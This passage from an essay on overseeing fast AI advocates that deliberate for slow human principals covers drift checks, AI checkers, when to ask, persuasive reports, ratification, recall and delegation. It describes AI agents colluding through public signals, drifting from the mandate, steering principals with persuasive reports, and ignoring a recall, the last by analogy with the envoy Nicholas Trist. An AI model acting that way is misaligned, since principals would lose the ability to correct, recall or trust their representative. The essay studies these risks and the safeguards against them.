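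| The advocate drifted | Flags it | Flags it, unless both drifted together | Finds it, unless the advocate talks her round |
| The principal changed her mind | Misses it | Misses it until she tells it | Finds it |

Her own check covers every row, but only for the few positions in the sample. The other two checks cover every position, and she has to sort out what they flag. If a frozen copy disagrees with 3% of 1,000 positions a day, reviewing those 30 would take her whole hour.

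### Who checks the checker?

The principal could also appoint an AI whose only job is to read the entire debate and compare her advocate's conduct with the mandate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, and in some workplaces it no longer is. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools to monitor the agents instead. Managing agents rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*).

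Even a fairly accurate checker can give the principal too many warnings to review, because most of the advocate's positions are sound. Suppose the advocate takes 1,000 positions a day and gets ten of them wrong. A checker that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound positions will report nine real errors and about 50 false alarms. At about two minutes each, reviewing them all takes nearly two hours. So the checker has to rank its warnings by how much the principal would mind each error, which requires it to understand her about as well as the advocate does.

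Making the checker more or less suspicious trades one kind of error for another. In the research that 冷眸 summarises, making agents more sceptical suppressed correct dissent, while keeping them open made them easier to manipulate. A very suspicious checker would fill the principal's hour with false warnings, and a trusting one might accept any explanation the advocate offered.

Appointing a checker also seems to start a regress. The principal needs a checker because she can't judge the advocate's work herself, but for the same reason she can't judge the checker's work. A second AI could check the advocate, but then she would have to trust that AI.

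One reply is that checking is often easier than doing. The advocate has to invent arguments and negotiate with hundreds of opponents, while the checker only has to decide whether a vote contradicts clause 2. This reply is convincing when the question is whether the advocate broke a confidence or voted without permission. It is less convincing when the dispute is about what clause 2 means, because deciding whether a fish's reaction to injury counts as serious pain is as hard for the checker as for the advocate.

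The checker can also be easier to trust than the advocate because fewer of the causes of drift apply to it. It needs no allies and takes no part in the debate, and the software can restart it every morning from the same saved state. It would still read what other members wrote, though, and some of that could influence it. Keeping it apart from the advocate also doesn't guarantee that the two won't favour each other. 冷眸 reports that agents in Anthropic's experiments came to fix prices together through public signals, without communicating directly.

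The principal can test the checker by planting faults. Before the session, she writes 59 positions that misstate her view and hides them among genuine ones. If the checker catches all 59, she can be 95% confident that it would catch more than 95% of similar faults. But she can only plant faults she thinks of, and the ones that matter most may be subtler.

Two checkers that work separately allow a rough estimate of what both have missed. If they find a and b faults, with c in common, the total number is about:

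a × b ÷ c

If one checker finds 40 faults and another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60. Together they have found 50, so about 10 remain. If the checkers share blind spots, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

Organising the checkers differently may reduce those blind spots, even if they run on the same model. 冷眸 describes a search for software bugs that used one Anthropic model in two ways. Copies working separately found 21 bugs, while a team of 45 sharing a forum found 266. Only 12 bugs were on both lists, so the team missed nine that the separate copies found. The team used about four times as much computing output and searched a much wider area of code, so its larger total doesn't show that its method was better.

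The most robust reply to the regress is that the principal can always do the last check herself. However many AIs have examined the record, she can judge a random sample of the positions they passed. If all 59 positions in her sample are sound, she has the same 95% confidence about the whole set, without having to trust any of the AIs. She does have to trust the software that drew the sample, but that is a simple program outsiders can inspect. At five positions a day, however, she can't establish that the error rate is much below 2%.

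A human principal might one day check an advocate by examining its internal processing instead of its words. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that tools for translating models' internal activity into text already support some of the company's monitors but aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

### When the advocate should ask

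All these checks look for mistakes the advocate has already made. The advocate could prevent some by asking its principal first. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed that a personal AI agent voting on its owner's behalf should ask the owner when it is unsure how they would vote and thinks the matter is important.

Even at ordinary speeds, agents in Claude sessions at Anthropic spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a human, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Those agents usually lose only time by waiting, but an advocate also loses influence because the debate goes on without it.

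To apply Buterin's rule, the advocate has to weigh that loss against the risk of guessing wrong. It should ask when:

p × L > a + d × w

Here p is the chance that the advocate's guess is wrong, and L is the principal's loss from a wrong vote. On the other side, a is the loss from taking up her attention, d is the loss from each subjective day of delay, and w is the wait in subjective days.

Suppose she rates a wrong vote on the main rule about animal experiments at 100 points and a wrong vote on a minor amendment at 20. A question costs her one point of attention, and each subjective day of waiting costs 0.2 points in lost influence. Her daily hour is on average 11 calendar hours away, so the thresholds depend heavily on the speed ratio:

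| Speed ratio | Average wait in subjective days | Cost of asking | Ask about the main rule if the chance of error exceeds | Ask about the amendment if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 points | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 1.9 points | 1.9% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 46 | 10.2 points | 10.2% | 51% |

At human speed, the advocate should ask its principal about almost anything it is unsure of. At 100 times human speed, it should never ask about a yes-or-no amendment if the wait is average, because even a coin toss is wrong only 50% of the time. On the main rule, it should vote without asking when it is 90% sure.

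The timing of a vote also affects whether asking her is worthwhile. If a vote on the main rule comes up ten subjective days before her hour, asking loses three points, so a 3% chance of error is enough to justify it. If the vote comes up just after her hour has ended, the wait is 96 subjective days, asking loses about 20 points, and the threshold rises to 20%. Members who know her timetable could schedule awkward votes for just after she leaves.

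Buterin's rule works if the advocate recognizes when it is uncertain, but it doesn't protect against an advocate that is confidently wrong. This is because the formula uses the advocate's own estimate of p. Suppose the advocate concludes that she would accept the painkiller tests and puts the chance that it is wrong at 1%, when the real chance is 60%. It multiplies 1% by 100 points, gets one point, and votes without asking her. Her true expected loss is 60 points, about six times the loss from asking her a question.

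Drift can also corrupt the advocate's estimate of importance. An advocate that has come to believe fish pain hardly counts may rate the vote at five points instead of 100. Even if it realises it has no idea what the principal thinks, it will multiply 50% by five and decide not to bother her.

Habermolt may have the same weakness. Its agents decide whether they know enough to join a discussion, and the platform tells them to say so when a user's profile gives no clear answer. Yet in the discussion where most of the opinions opened with the same phrase, every agent had judged that it knew its user well enough to take part. It seems more likely that many of the agents were confident about opinions that came mainly from the model than that their users really agreed.

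The principal shouldn't leave either estimate entirely to the advocate. She can set the stakes for each topic herself before the session and require questions on the most important ones, however confident the advocate is. A question can also be triggered when the advocate disagrees with the frozen copy or the second advocate, since neither trigger depends on the advocate's own confidence.

She could also reserve one of her four daily questions for a position drawn at random from those the advocate was surest about, which would give her 30 answers over the session. These could expose a badly overconfident advocate. If it were right 99% of the time on such positions, as it claims, she would have less than a 4% chance of rejecting two or more of the 30. Confirming the claim would take many more answers, about 299 without a fault.

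## Reporting back and getting the principal's approval

By the last day of the session, the advocate in the worked example has been arguing for eight subjective years, and the principal has an hour to judge the result. Suppose the members have drafted a rule that bans painful experiments on mammals and birds unless the results are likely to save many lives. In return, biologists may carry out 200 painful experiments a year on fish purely out of curiosity. The advocate thinks the principal should accept. But clause 2 of her mandate records her view that curiosity alone can't justify serious pain, so under clause 4 the advocate needs her agreement.

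She can read about 7,000 words in half an hour, which leaves half an hour to think. A report of that length has one word for every 93,000 words of debate. It needs at least five things, and in this case they might look like this:

1. **What changed.** You believed that curiosity alone never justifies serious pain. I now think it sometimes does.
2. **The decisive reason.** Nobody can tell in advance which research will save lives, so a ban on curiosity would also stop some experiments that you would allow.
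3. **The strongest objection.** The same reasoning would excuse almost any experiment on any animal.
4. **What I conceded.** I stopped asking for a ban on painful fish experiments in year three, in exchange for the protection of birds.
5. **What cannot be undone.** The members can't amend the rule for ten years, and the fish will be dead.

The second item should contain only reasons without which the advocate would have decided differently. If it listed 40 considerations, the principal couldn't tell which to examine. The third should be an objection that the people who hold it would recognise as their own. The fourth is the easiest to leave incomplete, because a demand that the advocate dropped years ago doesn't appear in the final text. The principal should read the fifth item first, since it determines how careful she has to be with the others.

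### Persuading the principal instead of informing her

The advocate could write all five items truthfully and still steer her towards a yes. Current AI systems are very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several kinds of human persuader over 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the topics, and were paid to prepare. These debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported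 it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the best debaters disappeared. A principal could limit her advocate's report in the same way. But the restricted AI still moved opinions by nearly ten points, as much as debaters who had spent eight hours training against it, so even a short report can be very persuasive.

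Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied.

These AI systems were told to persuade, whereas an advocate would be told to inform, but the two can look alike. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested eight strategies in experiments with 76,977 people. Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence worked best, while telling it to appeal to the listener's own moral values worked less well than just telling it to be persuasive. The principal therefore can't protect herself by watching for emotional language. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had initially disagreed. About 30% of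 the claims made under those conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

An advocate could also become persuasive without anyone intending it, for example if its supplier trained it on which reports principals had approved. That training would select for much the same skill as one of the 2025 experiments did. In that experiment, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the listener most, and the system sent that one. This raised the effect of a small model from about six points to nine.

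Personalising the arguments added less than half a point on average. This is mildly reassuring, because an advocate knows its principal well enough to tailor arguments to them. But the models in that study had only a person's opinion, their brief explanation of it and a few demographic facts.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI persuasion also has sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions, which takes about as much effort as approving a report.

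The principal can reduce the danger by reading the report and writing down a provisional verdict before she questions the advocate. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

Waiting would help too. In the 2025 work, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically after ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A principal who decides within the hour does so when the effect is near its strongest. Delay is a problem while the session lasts, but afterwards the fast members could pause or do something else while she takes a month. Her agreement might fade because she has forgotten a good argument, so fading doesn't show that she was wrong to agree. But if she no longer remembers why she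 agreed to the fish experiments, she should reread the report before the rule becomes permanent.

### A second report from an opponent

Another remedy is to have an opposing advocate write a report too. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, before and after they either questioned one AI adviser, which argued for a randomly chosen side, or heard two advisers argue against each other. Accuracy went from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advisers and from 61.4% to 60.0% with one.

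The second average doesn't show how many people changed their answers. About half of the people who had been right gave up the correct answer when a single adviser contradicted them, and 75% of those who had been wrong accepted its correction.

A single adviser is therefore very useful if it is usually right. In the experiment it was right only half the time, by design, and a decent advocate should do better than that. The published figures for participants with mainstream views on COVID-19 allow a rough comparison. Let q be the chance that the person is wrong and the adviser who contradicts them is right. The chance that they end up with the correct answer is:

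one adviser: 0.775q + 0.395(1 − q)

two advisers: 0.433q + 0.866(1 − q)

One adviser and two advisers do equally well when q is about 58%. If q is 80%, one adviser leads to the correct answer 70% of the time and two advisers only 52%. If q is 30%, one adviser gives 51% and two give 74%. Some of these percentages rest on only 40 sessions, so the point where they are equal could easily be elsewhere. Still, an opposing report seems to protect the principal from a bad advocate but make her too slow to accept corrections from a good one. She learns something about which kind she has from her random checks during the session.

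*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments. Its five experiments with human judges had 507 participants in all. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words, so the principal could read such a debate in two and a half minutes.

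The principal might prefer an AI to read the debates for her. Most of the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested gained little from the debates, and some became less accurate. But before reading any arguments, several of those models were right about 85% of the time when they weren't told to hold a particular belief. The humans were right far less often, even after reading the arguments. On a purely factual question, she may do better asking a separate AI than judging a debate herself.

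Whether curiosity can justify pain isn't a factual question, so there is no correct answer we can use to check whether a debate improved her judgment. An opposing report would at least let her see whether she still approves after reading the best case against doing so. The copy of the advocate frozen on the first day could write that report, since it can read the whole record and still holds her original view. She could read two 2,000-word reports and three short debates in about 25 minutes, leaving 35 to decide.

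### Envoys who exceeded their instructions

Before the telegraph, governments had a similar problem with their envoys, who might wait months for an answer from home. A government gave its envoy written instructions and often made any agreement subject to its own approval, known as ratification. It could then refuse to be bound if the envoy had exceeded those instructions.

In 1809, Britain rejected an agreement made by its minister in Washington, David Erskine. He had agreed with the American secretary of state, Robert Smith, that Britain would lift its restrictions on American shipping and the United States would resume trade with Britain. The foreign secretary, George Canning, had instructed Erskine to insist on several conditions, above all that the Americans not trade with France while Britain was at war with it, but Erskine made the agreement without them.

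On 25 May, Earl Bathurst told the House of Lords that the arrangement was wholly unauthorised, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Earl Grey suggested that Erskine might have misunderstood his instructions, but Canning said that Erskine had directly contradicted them. Hansard's *Dispute with America* shows that the Commons was still discussing Canning's charge a year later. According to the chronicle *North America 1809*, Britain was to have lifted the restrictions on 10 June, and President James Madison withdrew the American side of the bargain on 9 August. By then, American ships had already sailed for British ports. The resentment that followed contributed to the War of 1812.

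The affair took nearly four months, from the agreement in April to Madison's reversal. An advocate running at 100 times human speed experiences that much time in a little over a calendar day. It can wait up to 96 subjective days for its principal's next free hour, so in practice the principal is about as far away as London was from Washington.

Hansard records that in February 1810 one MP argued that good faith between the nations required Britain to disavow Erskine's agreement completely, and that whether Erskine's instructions had been wise was a separate question. Ratification has combined these two questions in different ways. According to the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the modern law of treaties, ratification used to be a formality in which a ruler confirmed that the envoy had held proper authority. If the envoy had, the ruler had to ratify. During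 the nineteenth century ratification became a decision about the treaty itself, largely because parliaments wanted control over what governments agreed.

A principal can leave the question of authority to her AI checker and spend most of her hour deciding whether she accepts the result.

### Secret limits on an advocate's authority

The group also needs a rule for agreements that an advocate had no right to make. Under Article 8 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), if someone with no authority to represent a state concludes a treaty for it, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. But under Article 47, if a representative has authority to bind the state and ignores a specific restriction on that authority, the state is still bound unless it had told the other negotiating states about the restriction beforehand.

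Unauthorised signatures are rare, but the International Law Commission gives some examples. At Stresa in 1951, a delegate signed a convention on the names of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, with authority only from Norway. In 1908, the American minister to Romania signed two conventions without proper authority. He had obtained his powers for one of them by letting his government think it was a different treaty. The governments ratified in both cases. A state can also confirm an unauthorised act by its conduct, such as by relying on the treaty's terms. By the same logic, a principal who claimed the benefits of a deal her advocate had no right to make would have accepted the deal.

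Article 47 protects people who negotiate in good faith and can't see the other side's instructions. If the group adopted the same rule, a principal who kept clause 4 of her mandate private would be bound when her advocate broke it. She could avoid this without publishing her views by announcing just the topics on which her advocate can't bind her. The other members would then know that any deal about the importance of animal pain was provisional.

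The principal could go further and make every agreement subject to her approval, but opponents who expect her to ask for more at that stage will hold back their best offers.

### What approval costs in waiting time

The group has to decide which agreements need approval, how long a principal has to object, what her silence means and whether she can accept part of a deal. With one free hour a day, and a room running at 100 times her speed, the choices cost roughly this much:

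| Rule | Subjective time before the matter is final |
|---|---|
| Reserved question: nothing happens until she answers | 46 days on average, 96 at most |
| Veto window of one calendar day | 100 days |
| Veto window of three calendar days | 300 days |
| 24 linked clauses, approved one a day | up to 2,400 days |
| One vote on the whole package, after three daily hours of study | up to 300 days |

A reserved question stops work on that topic, while under a veto window the members carry on as if she had agreed. Reserving a question delays work on it by an average of 46 subjective days. With a veto window, the members lose 46 days of work only if she objects, so if there is a 10% chance of that, the expected loss is less than five days. A veto window therefore loses much less time when the group can reverse the decision. A veto window is useless for the fish experiments themselves, because no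 later vote can undo the pain. It also puts her under pressure, since the other advocates will have spent weeks building on the provisional deal by the time she sees it.

Diplomats have a version of this called signature *ad referendum*, which is provisional until their government confirms it. In principle, confirmation takes effect from the date of signature. An advocate could cast votes on the same terms, so that the principal's later approval would still count.

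Treating silence as consent saves time when a principal is ill or busy. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that doesn't object within 12 months normally accepts another state's reservation, an exception that state has claimed for itself. A state that wants to declare a treaty invalid must usually give the others at least three months to object. If the group measured such a window in the advocate's time, three months would last 22 calendar hours. The window could open just after the principal's daily hour ended and close before her next one began. The group should instead measure the window by the daily hours she attends.

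Under the convention, a state can lose its right to challenge a defective treaty by going along with it, but only once it knows the facts. A principal's silence should likewise count only after she has opened the report. Even then it is weak evidence of agreement, because few Habermolt users corrected their agents. The group could treat silence as approval on routine matters and as refusal on irreversible ones. If it required an explicit yes for everything, a principal who was ill for a week would delay the advocates by 700 subjective days.

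Package votes address a different problem. A bargain may fall apart if each side can reject the parts it dislikes. American trade negotiators had this problem after the 1967 Kennedy Round of tariff talks, when Congress refused to carry out some of what they had agreed. The Trade Act of 1974 introduced fast track, a procedure in which Congress votes yes or no on a finished trade agreement, by a deadline and without amendments. Other governments could then make their final offers without expecting Congress to reopen the deal. But Congress can still change its own procedures, and in 2008 the House of Representatives suspended the deadline for an agreement with Colombia, which Congress didn't approve until 2011.

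For a slow principal, a package also saves a lot of time. If the animal rule has 24 clauses and each depends on her answer to the previous one, approving them one a day would take most of the session. But a package gives power to whoever assembles it. If she values the protection of mammals and birds at ten points and the fish experiments at minus three, she will accept the package for a gain of seven, even if the advocates could have agreed on the protections alone. She can't tell whether the deal required the fish clause or her advocate just didn't oppose it.

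Package votes that require unanimity are also more likely to fail in large groups. If 50 principals must all approve and each independently has a 95% chance of approving, the package passes only 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). The group would probably need to decide on the package by majority and let each principal vote separately on the few questions she had reserved. Those separate votes could still undo the bargain, so each principal should reserve very little.

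Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) combines consultation during a negotiation with approval at the end. In its sketch of automated negotiation, each person tells an AI delegate what they want. The delegates negotiate through a neutral mediator, which can receive confidential information from each side without passing it on. During the negotiation, each delegate brings its principal interim updates and decision points, following much the same rule as Buterin's about when to ask. It then returns with a proposal and an analysis of the trade-offs, including why it would be hard to get more.

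This would help with the fish clause, because the analysis should explain what the clause was traded for. But Forethought imagines delegates finding complicated bargains in minutes, and they would have to wait for a human at every decision point. With one hour a day for 30 days, the principal can answer at most 30 questions that each depend on the one before. Forethought also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make an AI serve a person's deeper interests instead of pleasing them in the short term. A delegate with that flaw would bring back proposals that are pleasant to read about. Another sketch in the series, a tool that flags persuasive but misleading sentences, might catch some of this, but it would help less against a report that misleads by selecting true facts.

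### The objection that the principal was absent

Even if the advocate represents the principal accurately, its report is honest, and she approves the rule after hearing both sides, a critic can still object that she never really went through the deliberation herself.

People value deliberation partly for what it does to those who take part. They have to find reasons their opponents might accept, answer objections and sometimes admit they were wrong. Someone who loses the vote has some reason to accept the result, because she had a chance to change the minds of those who outvoted her. When advocates deliberate instead, the people who will live under the rule never have to answer one another, and they may understand their opponents no better than before. Advocates who represented them more accurately wouldn't meet this objection, because the people themselves still wouldn't have deliberated.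 Burke objected to people deciding before they had heard the debate, and here everyone with a vote is in that position.

Low and Duys, who built Habermolt, call the objection the most fundamental challenge to their approach in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (2026). They worry that people who send an agent to argue for them will lose the skills and civic habits that arguing develops. They also accept that predicting someone's vote falls far short of having a mandate to cast it. They reply that agents should represent people who would otherwise have no say because including them directly costs too much.

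That reply works well for a tenant who can't attend every committee meeting, but is less convincing for the baseline human, who is absent because the others chose to deliberate at 100 times her speed. If they could have slowed down, having advocates available gives them an excuse not to.

A second reply is that deliberation also matters for its results. If a fast session finds a better rule on animal experiments, the animals benefit whether or not the session made any human wiser. The objection therefore isn't decisive, but this reply doesn't answer it, because the principals still have to obey and defend a rule whose reasons they may only half understand.

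I think the best reply is that the principal doesn't have to be so absent. Her 30 hours are comparable to the few weekends that members of a citizens' assembly spend together. She could use some of them to argue with other people or their advocates, though that would leave her less time to check her own.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people change their views because an advocate deliberated for them while they were away. Anthis and colleagues measured a shift in preferences in their budget experiment, but the interview may have caused some of it.

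There is better evidence about people who do the arguing themselves. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed a political issue with an AI partner, some defending their own view and others the opposite one. People who defended their own view against the AI's counterarguments softened their position and thought better of those who disagreed with them. Arguing the other side brought a delayed increase in empathy. The researchers had expected arguing the other side to be more effective.

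The principal could do the same with a copy of an opponent's advocate, slowed to her pace so that nobody in the room had to wait. Ten minutes a day would give her five hours of argument over the session. But clause 7 of her mandate leaves her only ten minutes a day, and she needs them for her random checks.

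## Recalling and replacing an advocate

The specimen mandate lets the principal withdraw her advocate's authority at any time, but to do so she has to notice the drift, decide what to do about it and tell the advocate. The other members also have to learn that it no longer speaks for her, and a successor has to replace it.

Her random checks cover only five positions a day, so suppose she saves them up, reviews her advocate's conduct once a week and takes a day to decide. At 100 times human speed, the steps take roughly this long:

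| Step | Calendar time | Subjective time in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3.5 days on average, 7 at most | 350 days on average, 700 at most |
| Deciding | 1 day | 100 days |
| Telling the advocate | About a second | Under 2 minutes |
| The others learning of it | A second to an hour | 2 minutes to 4 days |
| A successor taking over | Seconds to weeks | Minutes to years |

By the time she has decided, the drift may have run for eight calendar days, which is 800 subjective days, or about 2.2 subjective years. On average, it will have run for 450 subjective days. If the drift begins in the last eight days of the session, the session may end before she can recall anyone.

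These figures hold only if she spots the drift at the first review after it begins. If she has only a 50% chance of spotting it at each review, the average delay grows by another week, to 1,150 subjective days.

Even daily reviews would detect drift slowly. If drift affects one position in 20, five random checks have only a 23% chance of including an affected one, so she would need more than four daily reviews on average to see the first sign. It is easier to suspend the advocate as soon as she suspects drift. This stops the drift from continuing during the day she spends deciding, though it leaves her without an advocate in the meantime.

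### An envoy who ignored his recall

A principal can notice a problem, decide to recall her representative and send word, yet still fail to stop the representative. In April 1847, during the Mexican–American War, US Secretary of State James Buchanan sent Nicholas Trist to Mexico to negotiate peace. President James Polk recalled him that autumn. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nicholas Philip Trist*, Polk feared that Trist's presence would make the Mexicans think the United States wanted peace enough to accept poor terms.

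The order took about six weeks to reach Trist, arriving on 16 November, according to the National Constitution Center's *The man who delivered California to the U.S.* He believed the chance of peace might disappear if he went home, so he ignored the order. On 3 December he told the Mexican leaders he was ready to negotiate, and on 2 February 1848 he signed the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo. The United States paid $15 million and got California and other land, about half of Mexico's territory in all.

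Polk sent the treaty to the Senate anyway. In his covering message (*Message Regarding Treaty Of Guadelupe Hidalgo*, Miller Center), he defended the recall by saying that Trist's continued presence "could be productive of no good". In a later message, he complained that much in the letters Trist wrote after his recall was "impertinent, irrelevant, and highly exceptionable". Four of those letters arrived after the Senate had received the treaty. The official record, *Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo*, shows that the Senate consented with amendments, one of which struck out a secret article.

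Polk could not easily reject the treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the 1848 Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo* explains that the treaty gave him everything he had asked for in Trist's original instructions. He now wanted more land, but public opposition to the war was growing, and he would have had to prolong the war to improve on terms he had once been willing to accept.

Slow mail explains only part of this. Trist kept negotiating for another 11 weeks after he knew that Polk had dismissed him, and nobody in Mexico stopped him. A group that deliberates on computers can more easily stop a dismissed advocate, because its vote-counting software can reject the advocate's votes even if the advocate refuses to step down.

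The delay would still matter. About four months passed between Polk's order and the signing, roughly as long as the Erskine affair lasted. In the worked example, a principal who sent her recall only to the advocate could come back for her next daily hour and find an agreement nearly finished.

Polk's right to refuse the treaty also gave him only limited protection. The power to withhold ratification works well against an agreement that is plainly worse than none, but much less well against an acceptable one that a better representative could have improved on. Suppose the principal recalls her advocate for giving way on fish, and before a successor arrives the old one produces a deal that protects every mammal and bird. She may feel she has to accept it, even though she had already decided that this advocate shouldn't be negotiating for her.

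Trist has a reasonable defence. He could see how unstable the Mexican government was, while Polk was relying on news several weeks old. An advocate could make the same argument about a principal who has read almost none of the debate. But people remember Trist partly because his disobedience turned out well, and a drifted advocate could be just as confident. If the principal let an advocate stay whenever it was confident that she was wrong, she would be unable to recall it when she most needed to.

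### Promises made before the others know

If an advocate makes promises after it is recalled but before the other members learn of the recall, someone has to bear the consequences. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out how the law in the United States handles this for human agents, and it distinguishes two kinds of authority.

An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that she wants it to act. She can normally revoke this authority at any time, even if she promised not to, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that it may act for her, and that belief traces back to something she said or did. Revoking actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the third party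 can no longer reasonably believe that the agent represents her.

Suppose the principal recalls her advocate at noon, and the chair posts recall notices once an hour. The other members won't know until one o'clock, which is 100 hours later for them. In that time the advocate ignores the recall and promises another member her vote for the fish experiments. The advocate has no actual authority to do so, but the other member has no reason to doubt its authority, so under these rules the promise binds the principal. It would not bind her if that member had already heard about the recall.

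The UNIDROIT Principles, a widely used set of model rules for international contracts, contain a rule similar to the American one. As quoted in UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, the rule is that the end of an agent's authority doesn't affect third parties unless they knew or ought to have known of it. According to an older treatise on contracts, Chest of Books' *Termination Of Agent's Authority*, the principal must notify everyone who has dealt with the agent and anyone else whom the agent's former position is likely to deceive. In a deliberation where advocates talk to each other for years, that probably means notifying every member.

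A public register would shorten the gap. The principal would record the recall there, and the group would require members to check the register before relying on anyone's promise. Everyone could then know of the recall within seconds of calendar time, or a minute or two of their own time.

The register does not address the much longer period before the recall. For an average of 450 subjective days, the drifting advocate was still her official representative, and the others were right to treat it as such. Many of its promises would bind her even if it had broken private terms of its mandate. An agent's actual authority also ends when circumstances should lead it to conclude that the principal would no longer consent, but an advocate that could recognise its own drift would be much less of a problem.

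The group could let each principal cancel promises that her advocate made shortly before a recall. If the window covered 450 subjective days, she could undo most of the damage in an average case, but nobody could rely on an advocate's promise until more than a subjective year after it was made. A window of 100 days would let others rely on promises sooner, but would leave her bound by most of the bad ones. The choice depends partly on how much the other members have to do in reliance on the promises. A member who promised a vote in return can take it back only if she hasn't yet voted.

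Concessions in argument are different because they are not binding. If the old advocate admitted that fish pain hardly counts, its successor can withdraw the admission. But other members may have spent a subjective year building a proposal on it, and they will object to starting again. The advocate should therefore mark which points it concedes only for the sake of discussion, as clause 4 of the mandate allows, and the software should keep that list for its successor.

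### How often people use the power

Voters seldom remove an elected official before the end of a term. Ellis (2026), in Ballotpedia's newsletter on American recall elections, counts 205 recall efforts against 329 officials in the first half of 2026. Only 34 of those officials faced a vote, and 79% of the 34 lost their posts, or 8% of everyone targeted. The long-run rate is higher. Voters removed 17% of targeted officials from 2010 to 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *2025 recall success rate behind 15-year average*, and the yearly figure ranged from 5% to 27%.

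Most recall attempts fail before anyone votes, usually because organisers have to collect many signatures. A principal doesn't need signatures, since she is her advocate's only constituent, but she has difficulty noticing that something is wrong. About 17% of recall efforts in early 2026 concerned data centre development, a decision that people can see and object to. When an advocate's views change gradually, the principal has no such event to react to.

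Officials can also obstruct their own removal. In Avenal, California, and Festus, Missouri, city council members voted against recall resolutions after the organisers had met the requirements, and the organisers went to court. Neither an advocate nor the company that supplies it should have a say in whether the advocate is recalled.

Closer evidence comes from liquid democracy, a system in which members can vote directly or hand their vote to someone else and take it back at any time. Many blockchain organisations, often called DAOs, use a version of it. They are online groups whose members vote in proportion to the digital tokens they own. Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki studied 18 of them from 2021 to 2023, with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. Hall reports in *What happens when anyone can be your representative?* that token owners had handed over only about 17% of voting power,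 and that their representatives took part in only 33% of votes on average. Owners did seem to choose with some care, because they handed more voting power to representatives who voted more often.

People rarely replace a representative once they have chosen one. Talmon and Elem (2026), in *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*, examined 11 months of records from Cardano, a blockchain whose token owners can change representatives almost free of charge. Of 220,784 people who had appointed a representative, 208,160 (94.3%) never switched. Talmon and Elem argue that inertia lets representatives keep votes even after becoming inactive or ceasing to agree with the people they represent. The figure somewhat overstates the inertia, because some people appointed a representative late in the period and had little time to switch, and others were presumably satisfied. But it fits the low rate at which Habermolt's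 users revised what their agents wrote.

People do react when they have a measure of a representative's performance to watch. Fan, Shu and Xie (2025), in *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?*, studied MakerDAO, an organisation that issues loans in its own cryptocurrency. Over two years they recorded 666 new or enlarged delegations and 483 withdrawals. They counted a representative's vote as correct if it favoured a proposal that traders seemed to expect would raise the token's value, or opposed one that they seemed to expect would lower it. When a representative's share of correct votes rose by one standard deviation, the tokens entrusted to that representative grew by an extra 1.5 percentage points over the next 30 days.

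MakerDAO's token owners did respond, though price movements on a single day are a noisy measure of whether a vote was right. Their response is less reassuring for the principal than it looks, because they could follow a price and had their own money at stake, but she has nothing like a price for judging whether her advocate was right about fish. Fan and colleagues also measured the response over 30 days, which would be her whole session.

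### Authority that runs out

If principals seldom use their power of recall, an advocate's authority could be set to expire unless the principal renews it. MakerDAO's delegation contracts expire after a year, and Cardano's representatives lose their active status if they go about 100 days without voting. Talmon and Elem suggest studying stronger versions, such as making everyone choose again periodically or letting the weight of an old appointment decay.

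For a fast advocate, the group would have to set the limit in subjective time. A one-year term sounds cautious, but an advocate at 100 times human speed would reach the end of it in less than four calendar days. The best length depends on how often the principal might be absent. Suppose she falls ill for a week just after renewing the authority, and that otherwise she would catch any drift when she next renewed it:

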